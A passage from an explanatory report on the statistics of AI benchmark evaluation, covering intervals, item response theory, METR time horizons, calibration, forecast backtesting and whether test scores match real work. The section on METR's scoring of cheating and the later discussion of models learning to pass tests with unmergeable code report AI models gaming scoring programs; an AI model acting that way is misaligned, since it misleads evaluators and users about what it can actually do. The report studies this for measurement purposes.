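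The formula at the start of this section gives a valid interval for the population of similar questions, but that interval is too wide for the fixed set. Two models can therefore differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond itself but not on the wider population of questions like it. Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, much as IRT does. On data from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for the wider population, but it requires extra assumptions about the data, which the evaluator has to check.

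The purchasing agency cares about the population, because it will never ask its chosen model the benchmark questions. But the population contains only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the agency's paperwork is a different kind of task, neither interval applies to it.

### Fewer models than there seem to be

Models also come in groups. Paquin and Jain used 1,000 entries for open-weight models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Some entries were duplicates, and the 869 distinct models came from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

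The number of independent models affects the uncertainty of any statistic calculated across models. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.30 between two benchmarks. With 1,000 independent models, the 95% interval would run from 0.24 to 0.36. With 50, it would run from 0.02 to 0.53, so the two benchmarks could be almost unrelated. The effective number of independent models is between 50 and 1,000, depending on how similar the models within each group are.

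The same applies to the 421 configurations in Zhu's copy of the leaderboard. Some are the same model at different reasoning efforts, such as high and medium, so they share training data. If the developer trained that model well on customer service tasks, all of its configurations will probably do well on them.

Researchers often calculate intervals by bootstrapping, in which they repeatedly draw a new sample from their data, with replacement, and recalculate the result. If they draw individual configurations, nearly every sample will contain some from each large family, so the result will hardly change from sample to sample and the interval will be too narrow. They should instead draw whole families, with all their configurations. With only five or six families, even this interval will be rough, so researchers should also show how the result changes when they leave out each family in turn.

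Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for estimating how hard the questions are. They split their models into two random groups of 500, estimated every question's difficulty separately in each group, and found a correlation of 0.992 between the two sets of estimates. This shows that 500 models are enough for stable estimates with that mix of model families. But a random split puts closely related models in both groups, so it can't show whether the difficulties would be the same for families outside the leaderboard.

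### When IRT has too few models

The number of models matters even more for the slopes in two-parameter IRT. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated these slopes separately in two random parts of the data from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the steepest slopes in the first part kept, on average, only 28% of their slope in the second. On HarmBench, the figure was 38%.

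This happens because picking the best 25 out of hundreds favours items that looked informative by luck. When the researchers added priors, which are assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Anyone who builds a short safety test from the "most informative" items should expect it to be less informative than it looked in the first fit.

With very few models, an IRT fit can fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 test-takers for two-parameter IRT but had only 15 models. The fit had not converged after two million function evaluations, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, when nearly all should lie between about −3 and 3. It still ranked the models almost exactly as the one-parameter version did, so a sensible ranking is not evidence that the item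 estimates are sound.

Rankings can also go wrong, as Jiang and colleagues found in simulations. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial results under three versions of IRT. Because they had set the true values, they could check how well four estimation tools recovered them, which they did under 18,000 conditions.

The four tools balance speed and reliability differently. Marginal maximum likelihood finds the best-fitting item parameters by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameters, which takes a lot of computing. Variational inference approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution. The neural method trains one network on the models and another on the items. Jiang and colleagues found that the classical methods could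 become impractical on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Frontier evaluations often have both problems. A typical set might contain one cluster of older open-weight models and another of recent frontier models, with very few in between, so the data provide little information about items whose difficulty falls in the gap.

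*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support. In its simulations, the variational tool py-irt was much less accurate than the classical tool mirt, and the researchers left py-irt out of their tests on real benchmarks. They were promoting their own method, but had no obvious reason to favour one existing tool over the other.

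Another weakness of the neural method is that its creators reported single estimates without intervals, according to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026). They used the method to conclude that mainstream benchmarks are saturated and probably contaminated. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* proposes a way to add intervals after the network has been trained.

The *Conclusion* of the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook is more optimistic, saying that one- and two-parameter IRT fit AI benchmark data well. This is compatible with the simulations, because a formula can describe the data well even if 35 models are too few to estimate all its parameters. Evaluators can test whether they have enough models by generating artificial data from their own fit, with the same number of models and the same clusters, and checking whether the tool recovers the parameter values they put in.

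### How analysts' choices change METR's time horizons

Two analysts can get different scores from the same data if they use different statistical models. In March 2026, METR corrected the statistical model behind its time horizons, which lowered the values for recent AI models by up to 20%. That change is small compared with the statistical error for a single AI model. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had run from about 2 hours to 21 hours. But the correction moved the values for recent AI models in the same direction, so averaging over more of them would not have removed the error. If horizons double every 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

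How METR scored cheating made a much bigger difference. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to around 20 months of progress at the same pace.

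An invented example shows how a few attempts can matter so much. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 60% of attempts, cheats in 10% and fails in 30%. An analyst fits a line relating the log-odds of success to the logarithm of task length, then extends it to the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

| Treatment of cheating | Success on eight-hour tasks | Estimated time horizon |
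|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 60% | 19 hours |
| Left out | 67% | 64 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 210 hours |

A 10-point change in the success rate on the longest tasks multiplies the time horizon by 11. The model still succeeds more than half the time on those tasks, so the analyst has to extrapolate to the task length at which success would fall to 50%, and a slightly flatter line makes that length much greater. METR's suite has the same problem with strong models, since few of its tasks take a person eight hours or more.

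Which of the three treatments is best depends on the score's purpose. Someone who wants to know how much work the model can be trusted to do should count cheating as failure. But this can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. An evaluator should publish the score under all three treatments, because the choice between them matters far more here than another hundred runs would.

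### Intervals from the Bayesian ECI

The Bayesian version of the ECI keeps many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the data, and reports the range of scores they imply. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are all within 1.5 points of it and have similar intervals. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year, so Fable 5's interval spans about five and a half months of progress.

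The intervals are narrower for models that score close to the two anchors that fix the scale, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-5.1 scores almost the same as GPT-5, and its interval is about 2 points wide. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B, a weak model from 2023, has a score of 54 and an interval from 33 to 72. Any error in the estimated distance between the two anchors affects every other score.

If the distance between the two anchors is wrong, the scores of Fable 5 and Opus 5 will both shift in the same direction, so overlapping intervals do not prove that the models' order is uncertain. To compare them, an analyst should count how often Fable 5 scores higher across all the plausible sets of values.

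A more ambitious extension of the ECI replaces its single scale with four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. It also places groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts, on the same axes. Only 6% of the results table is filled in, and the average test-taker has about six scores.

With so little data, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups lower on the agentic axis than the other six did. Both solutions fit the data equally well. The frontier models' positions were nearly the same in both, but the projected dates at which they overtake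 various human groups differed by a few months to several years.

An interval from only one of these solutions would not have shown the disagreement. Because of the second assumption, the score of a new model with few results partly reflects the expectation that it is better than its predecessor, so the score is poor evidence that it is better.

### Fifty-two results from one programme

Data from several sources can reveal errors that don't show up in any one of them. Costa collected 71 quantitative findings about frontier AI progress, mostly benchmark results. Of these, 52 (73%) came from METR's time horizon programme, and the other 19 came from 15 sources.

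To summarise this concentration, Costa squares each source's share of the findings, adds the squares and divides 1 by the total:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k s_k^2} = \frac{1}{0.542} \approx 1.85$$

The figure of 1.85 measures how concentrated the 71 findings are by source, not how much information they contain. They are about as concentrated as if slightly fewer than two sources had contributed equally. METR's 52 results are useful for comparing models, but they share tasks, scoring rules and estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

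If METR overestimated every human completion time by 30%, all 52 horizons would be 30% too long, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the error. The doubling time would stay the same, because a constant factor does not change a growth rate. But if METR overestimated the times only for long tasks, progress would look faster than it was. Another group would have to time its own human testers on its own tasks to detect such errors.

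Costa's figure describes an audit of 62 selected systems. The audit began as an attempt to relate time horizons to training compute, so it was likely to contain many METR results, and a broader collection would probably be less concentrated. Still, anyone who cites a dozen time horizons as separate evidence for a trend is relying on one programme.

### What an interval leaves out

An interval covers only the sources of error that the evaluator allowed to vary. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, plus or minus 28, and a 28-point difference changes the odds of success by about 17%. Because CAISI fixes the scaffold and token budget, the interval doesn't reflect how much the score would change with the agency's own software.

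Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much scaffolds matter for agentic tasks, using 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Their reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models regardless of scaffold.

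Adding tasks would barely help. Even with an unlimited number of similar tasks, the reliability of the model rankings would rise by at most 0.10, because it can't exceed:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 0.67. With eight scaffolds, the limit is 0.89.

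Of the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues describe in most detail, six had only two scaffolds and three had three, so estimates of how much scaffolds vary are uncertain. For someone building an index, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks rather than one would raise the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

Evaluators can include some of these errors in the reported uncertainty by repeating the test with different prompts, scaffolds and graders. If the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 4.6 points and the choice of scaffold contributes 5, the total standard error is 6.8 points. Using four times as many questions would reduce the error from the choice of questions to 2.3 points, but the total only to 5.5.

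Other errors push a score in one direction, and repeating the test will not reveal them. If a model saw a fifth of the questions in training and solves 95% of those but only 65% of the rest, it will score 71%. With 10,000 independent questions, the interval would run from about 70% to 72%, well above the 65% it would score on new ones. An evaluator who suspects this can publish a second score under a stated assumption, for example by leaving out every question that was public before the model's release.

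## When is a score calibrated?

Suppose the purchasing agency uses a model's score to predict how often the model will succeed on forms at each of three levels of difficulty. It then tests the model on 300 forms, 100 at each level.

| Forms | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 35% |
| Easy | 80% | 60% |

The predictions rank the three levels correctly, but all are too high. If the agency hires enough staff to redo 150 forms, it will have 195 to redo. The c statistic doesn't measure this error, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. It is 0.74 here and would still be 0.74 if the predictions were 2%, 5% and 8%.

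Real predictions can have the same weakness. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 predicted benchmark scores from written descriptions and missed by nearly 15 percentage points on average. Predictions of which setup would score higher were more reliable.

### Measures of calibration

Calibration in the large compares the average prediction with the average result. In the table these are 50% and 35%, so the predictions are 15 points too high on average. A reliability diagram plots each prediction against the observed rate. Perfect predictions would lie on the diagonal, but all three of the agency's points lie below it.

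The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability and *q* is the actual one. Perfect calibration means an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) explains that predictions are too extreme when the slope is below 1 and too modest when it is above 1.

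The agency's data give an intercept of −0.77 and a slope of 0.90. If the forms are independent, the slope has a standard error of about 0.13, so it may well be 1. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is −0.81, nearly six standard errors from 0. The odds of success are therefore about 45% of the odds the agency predicted, and the data show little evidence of any other error.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0:

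$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the agency's predictions score 0.210. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a way of splitting this score into three parts, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. For the agency, the split is:

$$0.210 = 0.2275 + 0.0242 - 0.0417$$

Predicting the average success rate, 35%, for every form would give a score of 0.2275. Miscalibration adds 0.0242 to that, and separating easy forms from hard ones subtracts 0.0417. Correcting the three probabilities would lower the score to 0.186 without changing the ranking.

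Evaluators also report the average gap between predicted and observed rates, which is 15 points in the table. This measure makes scores look worse calibrated than they are when the sample is small. If a perfectly calibrated score predicts 50% for ten tasks, the observed rate will differ by about 12 points on average, because chance errors in either direction count as gaps. With 100 tasks, it will differ by about 4. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) propose corrections and warn that predictions can appear worse calibrated for small groups of patients than for large ones for this reason alone. The same can happen with scores for a model family that has few results.

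### From an index to a probability

A score of 800 or 140 can't be calibrated by itself, because it doesn't predict how often anything will happen. An evaluator has to add a precisely stated event, a population of tasks, and a function that turns the score into a probability. For example, the event could be that the model completes a form without errors on its first attempt, and the population could be the forms an agency received last year.

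*CWE-bench* (2026) supplies all three for software security. The event is passing a task in one attempt, the population is the benchmark's 250 tasks, and the function is the one-parameter IRT curve. For a task of median difficulty, the curve gives success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of AI agents. These rates are fitted values, so they don't show how well the curve predicts success on new tasks.

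For the ECI, each benchmark's curve gives an expected score, the chance of solving a question drawn at random from that benchmark. Epoch AI has published the curves and underlying results for three benchmarks. The table uses two of these, OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and FrontierMath. The middle row averages the configurations with an ECI between 138 and 139.5, of which 12 have OTIS results and 10 have FrontierMath results.

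| ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| 129.1 (GPT-4o, November 2024) | 6% | 0% |
| 138.6 (average) | 56% | 5% |
| 150.0 (GPT-5, medium reasoning) | 87% | 25% |

METR's time horizons use task length in place of difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes and the 50% horizon about 12 hours, so its predicted success falls from 80% to 50% as tasks become about ten times longer.

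The curve fits very short tasks badly. It predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail, and fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. A model's predicted success on day-long tasks therefore depends partly on how often it fails tasks that take a few minutes.

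A prediction for a typical task can also be too optimistic for a random one. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier by 2 units of log-odds, and a third are harder by the same amount. The model's chances are then 80% on the typical tasks, 97% on the easier ones and 35% on the harder ones, which average 71%. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that this difference is very large in METR's data. It puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random tasks.

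METR researchers replied that their curve is closer to the random-task definition, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. One of them had built a similar statistical model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's published values. He suggested that the post had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. This seems plausible, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) have measured human times.

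Very high success rates are even harder to check. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors. Even if a model solved all 300, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%.

### Are equal steps equal gains in ability?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive at any level. The objection is that capability has no natural unit. Take any increasing function *g*, such as one that stretches the top of the scale, and relabel each model's capability *C* as $C' = g(C)$. The predictions stay the same if the curves change to match:

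$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C - D_b)\big) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(g^{-1}(C') - D_b)\big)$$

The two scales fit the data equally well but differ in which gains they show as large. Epoch AI's scale follows from assuming that every benchmark has a logistic curve, which is convenient but not a fact about ability.

The size of an advance depends on the scale used to measure it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. This update was a bigger advance in hours than all previous progress combined, but it was slightly more than one doubling. Epoch AI says that a doubling corresponded to about 5 ECI points when it launched the index, so the same update would be about 6 points.

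A step on a score scale has a meaning once evaluators link it to observed success. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point gain triples a model's odds of solving a task, whether the model starts at 600 or 1000. But this holds only for tasks like those CAISI used. METR reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, using the same method for both. In the ECI table, the effect of a step also depends on the task. The step from 129 to 139 added 50 points on OTIS and 5 on FrontierMath, while the slightly larger step from 139 to 150 added 31 on OTIS and 20 on FrontierMath.

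The objection is correct about the scale, but it matters less for calibration. The agency needs to know how likely the model is to process a form correctly, and relabelling the scale doesn't change that probability. The agency also has to decide for itself how much an improvement is worth. Tripling the odds raises success from 50% to 75%, or from 97% to 99%, and the second change may matter more if someone has to check every form until errors are very rare. The objection is much more serious for claims that AI progress is speeding up, because progress that accelerates in one unit can be steady in another.

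### Opposite errors in two families

A curve can be correct on average even if it is wrong for every model family. The 12 configurations behind the 56% in the ECI table are six Anthropic models and six from other developers, and both groups have an average ECI of 138.6.

| Group | Average OTIS score | Error if the prediction is 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46% | 10 points too high |
| Other developers | 65% | 9 points too low |
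| All 12 | 56% | none |

Checking only calibration in the large would reveal no problem, but the scores would mislead a buyer comparing Claude with a rival for mathematical work by about 19 points. Errors on benchmarks outside the index could be larger.

The developer may not be the only cause. Three of the Anthropic results are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different thinking budgets and average 53%. The other three have no listed thinking budget and average 39%. Evaluators should check calibration by configuration as well as by family. Specialised training can produce even larger errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B scored 66% and Falcon-40B scored 25%, although both had an ECI of about 104.

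### Recalibrating for a new family

An evaluator who finds such an error can adjust the intercept, adjust both the intercept and the slope, or refit the whole curve. For the agency's forms, the results would be:

| Method | Hard | Medium | Easy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.210 |
| New intercept | 10% | 31% | 64% | 0.187 |
| New intercept and slope | 12% | 32% | 62% | 0.186 |
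| New rate for each level | 10% | 35% | 60% | 0.186 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the intercept. The last two methods look slightly better partly because the Brier scores come from the same 300 forms used for the adjustment.

There is no established minimum number of results for AI models, but the agency's data allow a rough calculation. Estimating the intercept with a standard error of 0.1, equivalent to about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, takes nearly 600 independent results. Estimating the slope with the same precision takes about 500, because the predictions range widely. If they ranged only from 40% to 60%, it would take nearly 4,000.

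Ebrahim's medical data support caution when adjusting models with small samples. In two tests, the share of patients with the outcome differed greatly between the old and new populations, and every prediction model did badly. In one, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 20 to 22 percentage points. Adjusting the intercept and slope using 500 new patients cut the gap to about 2 points, and using 100 helped less. In Ebrahim's simulations where the population had not changed, adjusting with 100 patients worsened models developed on 500 patients. Isotonic regression, which refits the whole curve and requires only that it never falls, did worst with both 100 and 500 patients.

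An evaluator should recalibrate when there is good evidence of a shift, and should adjust the intercept first. METR's data support this order. When METR hid one group of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results, its predictions were best with one slope shared by all the AI models.

Task results from one model can recalibrate predictions for that model but not for its whole family, because the next version may have a different error. For an index like the ECI, each model also supplies only one point per benchmark, so estimating a family's slope requires at least two models with very different scores, and checking the fit requires more. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a method that can use results from smaller models in a family, such as Qwen 2 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, to construct a prediction interval for a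 larger, untested model in the same family.

### Backtesting forecasts

Forecasters also use scores to predict what future models will do. To backtest such a forecast, an evaluator checks that it uses only the scores available when the forecaster made it, then compares it with what happened. A good fit to past data doesn't show that a forecast will be accurate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results. All four had a Brier score of 0.067, but their predictions for the future differed widely.

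The evaluator should use a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

For numerical forecasts, the usual check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), language models gave 90% intervals for numerical questions. The best model's intervals contained 79.1% of the outcomes, and DeepSeek v3.2's contained 61.5%. Small samples can't establish this kind of overconfidence, because even well-calibrated 90% intervals have a 7% chance of missing three or more of ten independent outcomes.

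Coverage alone rewards vague forecasts, since an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the benchmark score. Evaluators therefore also need to consider width. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted held-back benchmark scores with 80% intervals. As more scores became available, coverage stayed near 80% while the median width fell from 32.3 points to 23.0. The interval score, for which lower is better, is the width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside the interval. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint. If the outcome is 82%, an interval from 52% to 72% scores 120, and one from 40% to 84% scores 44.

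Several forecasts for the end of 2025 have resolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used capability scores to make forecasts for January 2026. For two benchmarks, it gave one forecast for models with basic scaffolds and prompts and another for models with better ones.

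| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began, updated for o3 | Survey median | Forecast from capability scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 54% or 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 55% or 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | none | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

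On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the survey medians missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. The survey's advantage was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 7 points and a forecast of no change would have missed by 9. Forecasters overestimated progress on that benchmark and underestimated it on Cybench, so averaging their signed errors would understate how far off they were. The scenario forecast *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

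The forecasts from capability scores did no better overall. They predicted that models would score 1 on RE-Bench, the level of human experts, around December 2026. Models reached that score about a year earlier. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks, so the true error may be somewhat smaller. The pairs of forecasts for the other two benchmarks describe different scenarios and have no stated probability, so nobody can check their coverage.

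The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk levels. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related decisions by one company are far too few to judge the forecasters' calibration. OpenAI also removed a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score that forecast.

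## Do scores predict performance in real work?

A score that predicts results on other benchmarks may still be a poor guide to real work, because benchmarks share features that jobs lack. Most benchmark tasks have clear instructions, include everything needed to solve them, and come with a program that marks the answer. Developers can use the same kind of program to reward a model during training. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that specifying a task precisely enough for a benchmark also makes it easy to optimise for.

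A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write code that passes but that no programmer would want to maintain. If it does, its scores will rise on every benchmark with similar tests, so scores on one benchmark will predict scores on the others well without revealing the problem. To detect it, evaluators need a criterion outside the benchmarks, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept the code.

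Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. Kapoor and colleagues note that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) may fail because a CAPTCHA or a limit on requests blocks it. It may also fail because evaluators can't afford to give it a large budget on each of hundreds of tasks.

### What an outside criterion needs

People who judge the work should have no stake in the result and should not know which model produced it. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because the employees put little effort into them.

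The work should also come with realistic context, such as unclear requests, existing material the model has to fit in with, and a chance to respond to feedback.

Finally, the study needs enough models to show a relation between the score and the criterion. With only five models, a high rank correlation can arise by chance, as it did for the useless office-work score. Some of the models should also have come out at about the same time, so that release date alone can't explain the relation.

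### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from open-source software projects and runs tests on the patches they write. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, to review 296 patches. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and covered 95 problems from three projects. The tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

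On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, but the maintainers would have merged their patches for only about 21%. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which left a gap of 24 points between the test pass rate and the adjusted merge rate. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

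The table shows the gap under different choices of data, and how much faster the test scores rose than the merge rates. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data | Gap (points) | Difference in yearly progress (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, not adjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
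| Only the scikit-learn project | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Only the Sphinx project | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap is large in every row, so the tests clearly overstated how many patches the maintainers would accept. The difference in progress changes sign between projects, and METR calls it only weak evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly than test scores.

METR's standard errors don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 patches, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large.

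The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem. The difference matters to a buyer because a programmer can often tidy up a working patch quickly. But when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the results were very similar, so minor fixes probably don't explain the whole gap.

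METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Newer models may do better.

### What METR claims for its time horizons

*Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026), a January note by a main author of the original time horizon paper, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. A four-hour time horizon, for example, refers to tasks that would take a person four hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours, and the model usually finishes such tasks much faster.

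A manager also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon might halve the number of times a person has to step in, but each failure would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

METR's tasks are also easier to hand over than most work. They are self-contained, and none involves going back and forth with a person, although most projects that last months require collaboration. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences that METR listed in the original paper, such as automatic scoring and the small number of tasks that punish mistakes.

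Witkin concludes that the time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. The METR author still defends the long-run trend, which he considers more important than any one model's horizon. A constant gap between METR's tasks and real work would not change that trend, so Witkin's objection is strongest against using a horizon to measure a model's ability at real work. The objection would also apply to the trend if the gap were growing.

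### Three hours or fifteen minutes?

METR's 80% time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared this result with a chart of research tasks inside OpenAI. By his reading, OpenAI's models reached 80% success on tasks of only about 15 minutes. The figures differ by a factor of about 12, but they measure different things.

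| | METR | OpenAI's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's own models, January to July 2026 |
| Tasks | a fixed set with automatic scoring | whatever OpenAI's researchers gave their agents |
| Success | meeting the task's scoring rule | finishing without human intervention |
| Task length | time a skilled person needs, measured or estimated | estimated time a person would need |
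| Source | an outside evaluator | the developer's data, as read by Naam |

Naam acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison but considers the gap too large for the differences in tasks to explain. However, most of it could come from how the two sources define task length. Naam notes in a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume an expert who is ten times faster, a METR task of 3 hours 6 minutes would count as about 19 minutes at OpenAI.

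The follow-up gives a larger gap, a factor of 33. But it compares an adjusted figure of 16 minutes at OpenAI with a METR horizon that Naam extrapolated from ECI scores, so extrapolation error could account for part of the larger gap.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has risen much more slowly than the forecasts. Figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published in November, allow a rough check of whether the same is true at other success rates. The last two rows of the table come from fitting a straight line through each month's two success rates, with their log-odds plotted against the logarithm of task length.

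| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely moved, as Naam says. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's. These horizons are rough, especially the 80% ones, which come from extending a line through two points to much shorter tasks. They still show that an analyst can find either slow or rapid progress in the same data, depending on which success rate they choose.

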